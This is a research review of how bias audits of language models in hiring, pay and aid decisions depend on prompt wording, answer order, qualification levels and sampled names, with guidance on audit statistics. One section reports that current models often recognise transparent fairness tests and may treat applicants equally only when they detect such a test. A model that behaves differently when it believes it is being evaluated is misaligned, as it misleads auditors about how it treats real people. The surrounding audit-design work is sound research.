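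One study compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" between prompt versions, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means no overlap. Most models averaged about 0.5, so the new framing moved about half the probability from one pronoun to another, mostly from "he" to "they". Making gender more prominent in two published bias tests also changed the scores significantly and sometimes reversed them.

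Part of this effect comes from changing the question, since asking for the "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind is different from asking for any word. Adding an instruction that doesn't mention gender is a better test of whether form alone matters, and the addition had a smaller effect in most of the models. Models may respond differently to bias tests because the tests resemble training text in which people write more carefully about gender. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that models know they are being tested.

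A similar effect could explain why Black women did best in An and colleagues' unspecified prompts, but pronoun tasks are very different from hiring decisions. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) used a task closer to hiring, in which 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for money. When the claimants plainly differed by race or gender, the median model gave everyone an equal share every time. When the prompts disguised the contrast by also varying the claimants' situations, it split the money equally in only 2% of the race comparisons and 28% of the gender comparisons.

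Different situations are themselves a reason to give different amounts, so the drop does not measure hidden bias. It does show a limit of the transparent version, because a model that always splits the money equally when the racial contrast is obvious will pass that test, whatever it does when the contrast is less obvious.

### Rating, hiring and pay

Even without measurement error, asking a different question about the same applicant can reverse the gap. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models 120 real résumés under men's and women's names, or under neutral names followed by pronouns. In separate prompts, they asked the models how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what total pay to offer.

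Women generally got higher ratings and were 14% more likely than men to get the job. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The overall pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar. It reached 11 cents for Mistral in consulting, but that was the largest gap among many combinations of model, industry and prompt, so chance probably inflated it. The study began as a 2024 thesis and used older models, including Llama2 and GPT-3.5, so its figures may not apply to current ones.

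Gerszberg and colleagues call this a double standard and conclude that men need fewer qualifications to earn higher salaries. Their experiment does not test that conclusion, because it did not vary the qualifications and measure how pay responded. The pay prompt also told the model that it was excited to hire the candidate, even for résumés it had rejected when asked about hiring. Employers pay only the people they hire, so to find the pay gap among hires, an auditor would have to ask about pay only for the applicants the model had accepted.

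Roy and colleagues found that a model may change a résumé's score without changing its recommendation on whether to shortlist the applicant. In one of their examples, the average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when they removed three required qualifications. A gap in scores therefore harms applicants only if it changes who gets an interview, and a small gap near the cutoff can matter more than a large one far above it. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), a model's forced choice also diverged from its written rationale in 34.2% of cases.

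### One applicant or two

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models rate applicants separately and also choose between pairs of them, across 70 occupations, using résumés generated with other prompts. Each pair had one résumé with a man's name and one with a woman's, and the models saw it twice, with the names swapped the second time. They chose the woman in 56.9% of cases, and all 22 significantly favoured women.

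When the models rated the same résumés separately from 1 to 10, the gap almost vanished. Women's average rating was higher by 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model had a significant gap. One reason may be that similar applicants can receive the same rating, but a forced choice doesn't allow ties, so even a slight preference can decide it.

That may not be the whole reason. If the rating differences followed a normal distribution and decided every pair, a gap of 0.09 standard deviations would give women at most about 54% of the choices. The direct comparison seems to have added to the preference for women, but the task also changed, from scoring someone's professional qualifications to choosing the better candidate for a particular job.

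#### The order of the résumés

The order of the two résumés mattered more than gender. The models chose the first applicant in 63.5% of cases. Since each gender came first half the time, this figure and the overall share of choices won by women imply that women won 70.4% of the choices when listed first and 43.4% when listed second. An auditor who always put the man first would have reported that the models preferred men, by 56.6% to 43.4%. That reversal would have been a measurement error, which swapping the order removes.

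The direction of the order effect varies. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two of them usually chose the weaker résumé when the stronger one came first. An auditor therefore cannot apply a standard correction for order and has to test both orders for each model. Vohra and Ravikiran also found an order effect as large as any demographic effect they measured.

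Switching between judging applicants separately and comparing them directly does not always change which groups do well. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used anonymised résumés with subtle cultural clues to ethnicity and gender. Chinese men most often ranked first, both in direct comparisons and when models scored and shortlisted applicants, while Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank last. Only the lowest group changed, from Indian applicants in direct comparisons to Malay women in scoring and shortlisting.

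### The language of the job advert

The job advert is also part of the prompt, and employers may overlook it as a possible source of bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small models act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. The candidates had identical qualifications, and the prompt explicitly stated their gender or race. In the gender test, half the adverts used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half used "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

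| Advert | Women's average | Men's average | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.72 | 6.85 | +0.13 |
| Communal | 7.53 | 7.11 | −0.42 |

The gap changes sign, but the reversal is uncertain. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested whether each gender's scores changed between the adverts, and found a significant change for women but not for men. They did not test whether the two changes differed. A rough estimate from their effect sizes, treating the ratings as independent, puts that difference at about two standard errors. Men's lead with agentic adverts is less than one standard error from zero.

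The jobs also differed, with titles such as "Regional Director" in agentic adverts and "Patient Care Coordinator" in communal ones. When the researchers hid the titles, women still scored 0.69 points higher for communal adverts than for agentic ones, compared with 0.28 points higher for men. The descriptions therefore matter, but they may still describe different work. A cleaner test would describe the same job in both styles.

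The race test came closer to this with pairs of adverts for the same job title. One advert promised equal opportunity and welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The other asked for things like a "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style", which the researchers call coded exclusion. In one version of the test, the models played a recruiter and rated the job, and in another they played a job-seeker of a stated race and rated their own interest in it.

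| Role and advert | White average | Black average | White minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, inclusive | 7.16 | 8.45 | −1.29 |
| Recruiter, coded exclusion | 6.16 | 6.25 | −0.09 |
| Job-seeker, inclusive | 8.11 | 8.48 | −0.37 |
| Job-seeker, coded exclusion | 7.42 | 6.88 | +0.54 |

Black candidates' recruiter scores fell the most under coded exclusion, but they started much higher and ended level with White candidates' scores. The researchers describe coded exclusion as penalising non-White candidates. An audit using only the exclusionary adverts would have found almost no racial gap, while one using only the inclusive adverts would have found a large gap in favour of Black candidates.

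In the job-seeker role, the gap does reverse. By the same rough method, both gaps are more than two and a half standard errors from zero, although the ratings came from only 20 pairs of adverts. The reversal is clearer than the one for gender, but it concerns whether a simulated person would apply, not whether an employer would accept a real applicant.

Two adverts that use synonyms for the same requirements should produce the same gap, so any difference between them counts as measurement error. An advert that welcomes underrepresented candidates gives the model information about what the employer wants, so it partly defines the decision, and its effect is not simply error. Companies' own descriptions can have less effect than this result suggests, since the gap hardly changed when Karvonen and Marks removed the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

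### Measurement error and different decisions

Averaging over many wordings, with the applicants in both orders, reduces measurement error because the quirks of each prompt partly cancel out. But averaging over different decisions discards information, because if women are ahead in hiring and behind in pay, the average describes neither gap. An employer who uses the model for both decisions needs to know both gaps. A model's bias therefore can't be summarized in one number, even with perfect measurement.

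An identity cue can be part of what an audit is meant to measure, or it can be a source of error. An auditor who wants to know how a system treats applicants with distinctively Black names should use names, and a different result for dialect is a separate finding. But if the auditor reports the result as "racial bias" in general, the choice of names becomes a source of error, because another reasonable cue could have given a different result.

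An and colleagues' qualification labels combine the two problems. Moving from "not qualified" to "highly qualified" changes the decision, so an employer would want to know if the gap differs between levels. But "somewhat qualified" should give the same result as a near-synonym, and An and colleagues didn't test any. If near-synonyms typically moved the gap in Llama2-13b by one point, most of the 8.2-point shift would reflect the stated qualifications, but if they moved it by six or eight points, the choice of phrase could account for nearly all of it.

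## Whether the reversals appear in newer models

An and colleagues tested models from 2023. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated their experiment on current models, with the same names under "highly qualified", "somewhat qualified", "not qualified" and no description. The evidence about newer models is therefore indirect. It comes from very large audits that used a single prompt and from smaller audits that changed the wording, the question format or the applicant's résumé.

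### Fourteen models and one prompt

Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether an applicant for an entry-level job should get a phone screen, yes or no. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs of applicants who differed in gender. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Model | Acceptance rate in the race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
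|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | No result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
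| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names and men. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and ten of the 12 with gender results significantly favoured women. After correction for the number of tests, seven of those nine racial results and nine of those ten gender results remain significant. GPT-3.5's racial gap is smaller in percentage points than that of Llama-3.1-8B, which favoured Black names, but larger in log-odds (about 0.26 against 0.12) because GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants.

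Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their only older model is GPT-3.5, and another audit found bias in the opposite direction for that model. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate applicants for teaching jobs, it rated women and minority applicants higher than men and White applicants. The two audits differ in the job, the application materials and the form of the answer, and they may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, so comparing them cannot show why their results differ. But one result for GPT-3.5 is clearly not enough to represent all the models of its time.

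Gao and colleagues also suggest that developers first pushed their models towards favouring Black names and then, as their methods improved, towards neutrality. OpenAI's and Meta's models fit this account, although the two Llama models also differ greatly in size. But the newer models from Anthropic and Google have slightly larger racial gaps than the older ones, and GLM-5.1, released in April 2026 and the newest model in the test, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. They also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, which would suggest a common cause in training. In the published figures, the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is 0.31, but without GPT-3.5 it is about −0.07.

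Some of the smaller gaps may be less certain than they look. The confidence intervals come from resampling the job postings but not the names, so they don't account for how the result might change with other Black or White names.

This audit cannot show whether the direction of the gap depends on qualifications. Schools, grades and job histories vary between pairs, but all the profiles are for entry-level jobs, and the paper reports only one average racial gap per model. The models also differed greatly in how selective they were, which could affect which group they favour if they weigh qualifications differently for different groups. Selectivity also varied between tests of the same model. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the instruction was the same.

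### Advantages that persist when the prompt changes

Several audits changed the prompt and found the same groups still ahead. In the teaching study, GPT-3.5 read each applicant's résumé and a transcript of a video interview, summarised their qualifications and then gave a rating. Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt, dropped the summary, added an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, and removed the interview. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the original district's student population was affecting the ratings. Women and minority applicants kept their advantage after each change.

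In the published version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the models as slightly favouring women and non-White candidates. In the earlier version, they ran the checks on GPT-3.5 alone, so they are evidence of stability in one old model. None of the changes made an applicant more or less qualified.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a Japanese setting. Women hold about 11% of managerial posts in Japan, so a model that had learned local patterns might favour men. The researchers used Claude to convert 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, put 12 male and 12 female names on each, and instructed five models in Japanese to score them on a ten-point scale. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher than the same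 résumés with male names, roughly a tenth of the standard deviation of a typical model's scores. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model without a significant gap.

Each résumé went to two jobs of different status, either finance manager and secretary or doctor and nurse. This comes a little closer to varying qualifications, because a résumé that is strong enough for the secretary job may be too weak for the finance manager job. Women led in all four jobs by similar margins.

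An instruction to ignore the applicant's name and gender lowered women's lead only to 0.137 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Replacing the name with a placeholder necessarily removed the gap, because it made the male and female versions of each prompt identical. It also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the applications without names.

The type of decision can affect the size of the gap. In the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), Rozado had models choose between a man and a woman with different records, then swapped the genders and asked again. Most models chose women slightly more often for promotions, university places and loans. They chose men and women about equally often when deciding whom to lay off, evict or blame for a failed project.

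Castleman and colleagues found that when models had to choose between equally qualified applicants, they generally chose White men least often. The results were similar across three wordings of the prompt, but for a business development job that required German, the gaps shrank or reversed. GPT-5 showed almost no gap.

In a large experiment described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés. According to Webster's (2025) summary in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, women received higher scores and Black men lower ones. The racial gaps that Gao and colleagues report do not rule out a similar disadvantage for Black men in their models, because an advantage for Black women could hide it in the average.

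### Rating one request or ranking several

Audits might disagree because their questions use different formats. To test this in *FairFund-Bench*, Martin Lukk wrote requests for help with medical bills, rent and education and gave them White, Black, Hispanic and Asian names. Fourteen models rated the requests one at a time from 1 to 5, and also ranked several side by side with no ties allowed.

When rating, the models scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 points higher and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. When ranking, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind White ones and Hispanic claimants 0.044 positions behind, with no clear gap for Black claimants. Only Asian claimants were significantly ahead of White ones when rated and significantly behind when ranked, and both confidence intervals come close to zero. These results therefore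 give limited support to the general conclusion that the format changes the direction of bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Their main test, fixed in advance, compared the gap in ratings between Black and White job applicants with the gap in their rankings. The two gaps differed by 0.01 standard deviations. The 95% interval, −0.15 to +0.17, is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one in *FairFund-Bench*.

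None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants were still rated 0.047 points higher than White applicants, about half the advantage in *FairFund-Bench*. In lending, they were rated 0.045 points higher, a gap of about three standard errors that would have been significant as a single planned test. In triage, the gap was close to zero. These results fit a small ratings advantage for Black people at least as well as they fit no advantage.

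Two of the models also rated the job applicants with step-by-step reasoning on, and their average lead for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. Employers may well use models with reasoning on, so the smaller figure may be closer to what happens in practice, although the test was small and exploratory.

#### How large a gap the data rule out

A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too imprecise to detect an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore used equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect of a chosen size. In hiring, they could rule out a rating gap above 0.084 points, just below the 0.090 in *FairFund-Bench*. For rankings, they collected 600 more sets of applications after seeing their first results, and could then rule out a gap above 0.052 positions in hiring, compared with 0.067 in *FairFund-Bench*. The lending and triage rankings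 were too imprecise to rule out a gap of that size.

The ranking comparison is flawed because the two figures are for different groups. The 0.067 penalty is for Asian claimants, while the 0.052 limit is for Black applicants, who had no clear ranking penalty in *FairFund-Bench*. The tighter result therefore does not show whether current models penalise Asian job applicants when ranking them.

Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would detect them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05, about the size of the effects in dispute, from zero.

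Listing an application first moved the applicant up the rankings by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic gap in the rankings was smaller, at 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, which may explain part of the disagreement with *FairFund-Bench*. The materials may also contribute, because when they reran the original aid requests on their own five models, the estimates were in the same directions as the published ones, although neither differed significantly from zero.

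### An apparent reversal caused by a faulty schedule

Vohra and Ravikiran tested two paraphrases of the original instruction, both of which asked for the same 1-to-5 rating. A faulty schedule gave Black names to weaker applications, so the first results looked like a large effect of wording.

| Instruction | Average rating, Black names | Average rating, White names | Black minus White | Difference in the quality of the applications |
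|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| First paraphrase | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| Second paraphrase | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| First paraphrase, corrected schedule | 3.23 | 3.17 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Second paraphrase, corrected schedule | 3.27 | 3.24 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

With the original instruction, Black applicants were slightly ahead. With either paraphrase, they were more than 0.4 points behind, although the regression estimate for the first paraphrase was 0.32 points. Based on these results alone, someone could have reported that a harmless change in wording reversed the model's bias.

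The cause was how the schedule matched names to applications. In the main test, every application had appeared under all 40 names. To save requests, the paraphrase test used only some of the combinations, and its schedule moved through the names and applications in steps that shared a common factor. As a simpler example, if four applications were given names in turn from a list that repeats White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, the first application would get only White names and the second only Black names, however long the list was.

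The last column of the table gives the difference between the ratings that the two groups' applications had received under the original instruction, when names and applications were balanced. The applications with Black names were weaker by almost exactly the apparent racial gap, so the wording had added nothing to that gap.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that the effect disappeared when they compared the groups on shared applications. They also reran the test with a corrected schedule that gave every application the same number of names from each group, and Black applicants were again slightly ahead under both paraphrases.

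The same mistake cannot explain the reversal in Llama2-13b, because An and colleagues used the same names and templates at every qualification level. But the mistake shows how easily an audit can produce a false reversal, especially when a follow-up test uses only part of the original material.

### Why an audit might find no gap

Current models usually recognise a transparent audit, in which several applications are identical except for the names, so a finding of no gap in such an audit may not carry over to ordinary use. In *FairFund-Bench*, the average racial gap in the money each model awarded was $36 out of $10,000 when the requests differed only in the name, and $121 when they also described different situations.

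*FairFund-Bench* offers three possible reasons for equal treatment in the obvious cases. The model may change its behaviour because it detects a test, the prompt may resemble bias tests in its training data, or the model may simply be right to treat identical requests equally. Vohra and Ravikiran's results give some support to the third. The models they tested gave ties to all sets of identical applications, including sets where the applicants' names came from the same group and only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. However, the models also tended to describe those sets as fairness tests, so the results don't show whether they treated applicants equally on principle or because they were being tested.

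Recognition is a weaker explanation for the lack of clear gaps in Vohra and Ravikiran's main results. Their ranking estimates come from sets of applications of varying quality. When asked an open question, the models rarely described these sets as fairness tests, and they never described single applications that way. They chose a fairness test much more often from a list of possible purposes, but they did so even for sets with no racial contrast, so the list overstates how often they recognize a test.

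A test can also miss bias if most of its applicants are clearly strong or clearly weak. In Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring test, the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points, or about one decision out of the 600 made for each group across the five models. The narrow margin of error suggests that names almost never changed the answer. This would happen if few of the 12 applications were borderline. The reversal in Llama2-13b appeared at "somewhat qualified", where the decision was much less certain. Both teams tested Qwen3.5-397B, and it favoured Black names by about one percentage point on Gao and colleagues' applications, which were much more varied.

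Some models may look fair because they hardly respond to the application. Webster audited eight AI services and found that several with little apparent bias could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. The answer format can also make a model look fair. In the study by Roy and colleagues, only Nemotron-3-Ultra gave significantly different scores to different groups of names. But when the researchers asked it for a yes-or-no recommendation and removed two required qualifications from the résumé, it did not become less likely to shortlist the applicant for any of the 14 jobs. A model that overlooks two missing qualifications in a yes-or-no test would probably show no gap between groups of names there either.

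### How much the prompt still matters

In newer models, changes to the prompt have affected the size of the gap more than its direction. When Karvonen and Marks added company descriptions, one model's racial gap rose to as much as 15 percentage points, but Black applicants stayed ahead. Women also stayed ahead in the Japanese study, which changed the language, the résumé format and the job. Results from some older models were much more erratic. Gerszberg and colleagues found that, with one instruction against bias, LLaMA 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

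The reversals sometimes appear in newer models. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's legal advice was slightly worse for Black users with some identity cues and slightly better with others, and Hoffmann and colleagues found a tiny reversal depending on experience in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both effects are much smaller than the 8.2-point shift in Llama2-13b, although the measures differ. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found a larger reversal in their job-seeker test, but they used small models, which judged a job's appeal rather than an applicant.

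If a current model slightly favours women with one prompt, an employer should therefore expect it to favour women with most similar prompts, but cannot assume that the gap will stay small. The evidence for a consistent direction is weaker for race, because many of the gaps are close to zero and at least one experiment found Black men at a disadvantage. It is weakest for changes in qualifications, because most of these audits kept the applicant's quality fixed or averaged over it.

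### Tests that vary the applicant's quality

Roy and colleagues ran the closest matching test on current models, using complete and weakened résumés, but their published results do not show whether any group led with one kind of résumé and trailed with the other.

Webster's first experiment also combined names with different levels of qualification. It used a strong résumé for a finance director, a moderate one for a human resources manager and a weak one for a senior vice president in fraud prevention. Three recruiters scored each résumé for its job, giving averages of 76, 55 and 33. Webster put 18 names on each résumé and submitted every version three times to 13 variants of the AI services, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The name effects varied by job and model. But each level of qualification was tested with a different job, so a gap that appeared only for the weak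 résumé might come from the weak qualifications or from the job. Each combination of race and gender also had only three names, so one unusual name could strongly affect a group's average.

The experiment that VoxDev describes avoids the first problem. The researchers randomly assigned work experience, education and skills to the résumés, so strong and weak records should be equally common under every group's names. An analyst could test for a reversal without labels by measuring the gap at each level of résumé quality.

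*FairFund-Bench* comes closer to the original design, though it concerns charity rather than hiring. Each request includes one of five explanations of why the person needs money, and like a qualification label, the explanation makes the same person look more or less deserving. Models gave an average of $469 more to people whose need had an outside cause, such as being laid off, than to people whose own choices had caused it, such as quitting a job. They gave $691 more to people in need through their own choices than to people whose need had a more stigmatised cause, such as drinking.

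The paper pairs every group's names with every account but reports the effects of race and of the accounts separately. The model responses are public, so other researchers could measure the racial gap for each account and see whether it reverses as the claimants become less deserving.

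## How to design an audit that does not rest on one prompt

An audit that can detect a reversal has to vary the applicants' qualifications, the wording of the prompt and the names, and measure the effect of each separately. Most audits of language models have varied only one or two of these. The statistical methods for separating the effects are decades old, and many come from survey research.

### Deciding what to measure

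The estimand is the exact quantity an audit sets out to measure. "The racial bias of this model" is too vague because the gap between racial groups can vary with the decision, the applicants and the prompt, so a usable estimand specifies all three. For example, an auditor might measure the difference in how often the model recommends interviewing applicants with White-sounding and Black-sounding names for a retailer's warehouse jobs, using prompts like those the retailer's recruiters write and applicants like last year's.

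Which prompts an audit should include depends on who will use the results. An employer that runs every application through one fixed prompt mainly needs to know the gap under that prompt, and would have to repeat the audit whenever the prompt changed. A regulator or researcher who wants to describe the model more generally needs the average gap across the many prompts that employers might write.

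*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The second estimate has a wider margin of error because the test includes only some of the possible questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not across all questions of that kind.

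### How the weights can set the sign

Suppose an audit measures the gap at several qualification levels. The pooled gap *G* is a weighted sum:

*G* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*g*ₖ

Here *g* is the gap at each level, *w* is the share of applications at that level, and the shares add up to 1. Both groups must have the same shares, or the pooled gap would include a difference in the quality of their applications.

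The table applies two invented sets of weights to the gaps between White men and Black women in Llama2-13b.

| | Unspecified | Highly qualified | Somewhat qualified | Not qualified | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | −4.19 | +0.81 | +4.00 | +0.24 | |
| First auditor's weights | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | −2.4 |
| Second auditor's weights | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% | +2.5 |

The first auditor would report that the model favours Black women and the second that it favours White men, although both used the same decisions. If only the unspecified and "somewhat qualified" prompts were pooled, the gap would change sign once "somewhat qualified" made up more than 51% of the total. A pooled gap lies between the smallest and largest separate gaps, so reweighting can change its sign only if the separate gaps differ in sign.

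Political scientists have the same problem when they ask people to choose between hypothetical candidates. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,583 people chose between politicians with randomly assigned characteristics. When every combination of characteristics was equally likely, being a woman lowered a candidate's support by 1.25 percentage points. It lowered support by 2.20 points when the candidates had the characteristics of actual Republicans in Congress, and raised it by 2.64 points when they had those of actual Democrats.

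These estimates come from simulations based on a model of the original answers. When de la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the original answers instead, they got similar figures, −2.87 and +2.84, but both confidence intervals included zero. Reweighting is imprecise when the experiment contains few profiles like those in the target population. An auditor who knows what an employer's applicants are like should therefore build the test set to match them from the start.

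The effect of gender on support for presidential candidates hardly depended on their other characteristics, so every set of weights produced nearly the same result. In a hiring audit, too, the choice of weights matters only if the gap differs between levels.

### Crossing qualification with group

To find out whether the gap differs, the auditor tests every group at every qualification level and reports each gap separately. With two groups and two levels, the analysis can use this equation:

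log-odds of acceptance = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × level + *d* × group × level

Group is 1 for White men and 0 for Black women, and level is 1 for "somewhat qualified" and 0 for an unspecified prompt. The gap is *b* in the unspecified prompts and *b* + *d* at "somewhat qualified", and *d* is the interaction. In Llama2-13b, *b* is −0.19 and *d* is 0.37, so the gap at "somewhat qualified" is +0.18. Testing whether qualifications change the gap means testing whether *d* differs from zero. A full reversal also requires the two gaps to have opposite signs.

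An interaction takes more data to estimate than an average. If the auditor divides the trials equally between two levels, the difference between the two gaps has twice the standard error of their average. Detecting an interaction as large as the average gap therefore takes four times as many trials. Using the same names at both levels reduces the standard error of the difference.

Hoffstedde and colleagues used this kind of analysis to test whether an instruction to ignore gender changed the gender gap. Their statistical model let average scores differ between résumés, name pairs and language models, but it assumed that the gender gap was the same for every résumé and language model. If the gap varies, the margin of error will be too small for general conclusions. An audit with many wordings should let both the average score and the gender gap vary between wordings.

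### Treating wordings as a sample

Qualification levels and prompt wordings need different treatment. An employer wants to know the gap at each qualification level, so the auditor chooses the levels deliberately and reports the gap for each. Wordings such as "Please assess this candidate" and "Assess the following candidate" are a sample of the many an employer could have used. The auditor uses them to estimate the average gap over all possible wordings, because the difference between any two is of little interest.

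An audit should also use several phrases for each qualification level. For the middle level, these could include "somewhat qualified", "partly qualified" and "meets most of the requirements".

Let *T* be the number of templates and *n* the number of trials with each, where a trial is one application submitted under a name from each group. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the true gap between templates, and *s* the standard deviation of the difference between the two decisions in a trial. The standard error of the average gap is

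√( *τ*²/*T* + *s*²/(*Tn*) )

More trials shrink only the second term. With a single template, the standard error cannot fall below *τ*, no matter how many applications the auditor submits, because every trial shares that template's wording.

Suppose the true average gap is 1 point in favour of White applicants, *τ* is 2 points, trial error is negligible, and the gaps under different templates follow a normal distribution. With one template, the standard error is 2 points, so the true average is only half a standard error above zero, and the audit gives the wrong sign 31% of the time. Using sixteen templates reduces the standard error to 2/√16 = 0.5 points and the chance of a wrong sign to 2.3%.

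The next table adds trial error, with *s* set at 70 points. That is about right if the model accepts half of all applications and its two decisions in a trial are unrelated. In practice, the two decisions usually agree, so *s* is smaller and the choice of template matters even more.

| Templates | Trials per template | Total trials | Standard error (points) | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
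| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.98 | 37% |
| 1 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 2.08 | 31% |
| 1 | 1,600,000 | 1,600,000 | 2.00 | 31% |
| 16 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 0.75 | 9% |
| 160 | 100 | 16,000 | 0.58 | 4% |

An auditor who uses one template gains almost nothing by running a hundred times as many trials. Spreading 16,000 trials over sixteen templates instead of one cuts the standard error by nearly two-thirds without using more model time. Gao and colleagues used only one instruction, so their confidence intervals can't show how much the gap would have changed with a different instruction.

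An auditor can estimate *τ* from the results by calculating the variance of the gaps measured under different templates and subtracting *s*²/*n*, the part due to trial error. For example, if sixteen templates with 1,000 trials each produce gaps with a standard deviation of 3 points, then *τ*² is about 9 − 4.9 = 4.1, and *τ* is about 2 points.

#### The same problem in mathematics tests

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how using few templates affects a test of school mathematics. Each template produces many versions of a problem with different names and numbers. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, one from each of 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, with ten problems from each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

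The usual confidence interval, which treats all 100 problems as independent, was about 13.5 points wide in both cases. With ten templates, the interval contained the true score only 51% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

Survey researchers measure this loss of precision with the design effect, 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, which is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. In an audit, *ρ* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between templates, *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²). In Qiu's data, that share was about three-quarters. In the hiring example above, it is less than a thousandth, but with *n* = 16,000 trials on one template, the design effect is still about 14, and the true standard error is nearly four times what a calculation that ignores the grouping would give.

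#### Where the wordings come from

The formula assumes that the templates are independent draws from the prompts of interest. Paraphrases of a single prompt may not be independent, because they share its structure and assumptions. An and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase one prompt four times, which probably produced less variety than five recruiters writing their own prompts would have. The choice of paraphrasing model can also matter, as Zayed and colleagues found when scores on a test of religious bias changed depending on whether ChatGPT, Llama 2 or Mistral had written the paraphrases. Prompts collected from employers would be a better sample. If those are unavailable, several people and models can each write some from scratch.

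### Treating names as a sample

An audit also needs several names per group. If acceptance rates for names within a group have a standard deviation of *ν*, and each group has *K* names, the choice of names adds a standard error of *ν*√(2/*K*) to the gap. Repeating the same names does not reduce this error.

The published significance results for Llama2-13b suggest a standard error of about one point with 50 names per group, which implies that *ν* is about 5 points. With five names per group, the standard error would be about three points, so an audit could easily miss the four-point leads that An and colleagues found.

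The number of names varies widely between audits: Morla and colleagues used five for each combination of race and gender, while Roy and colleagues used 40. Morla and colleagues published their full list and repeated the analysis with each name left out in turn, which can reveal whether one unusual name produced the result. Salinas and colleagues also checked for unusual names and concluded that a few outliers did not explain their gaps. Neither check measures how much the result would change with an entirely new set of names. Measuring that requires including the variation between names in the standard error.

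The choice of names may matter less in newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated that differences between individual names had a standard deviation of only 0.004 on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of the outcome. Leaving out any one of their 40 names changed no main result by more than 0.02. An auditor can run a small pilot to find out whether a model needs ten names per group or a hundred.

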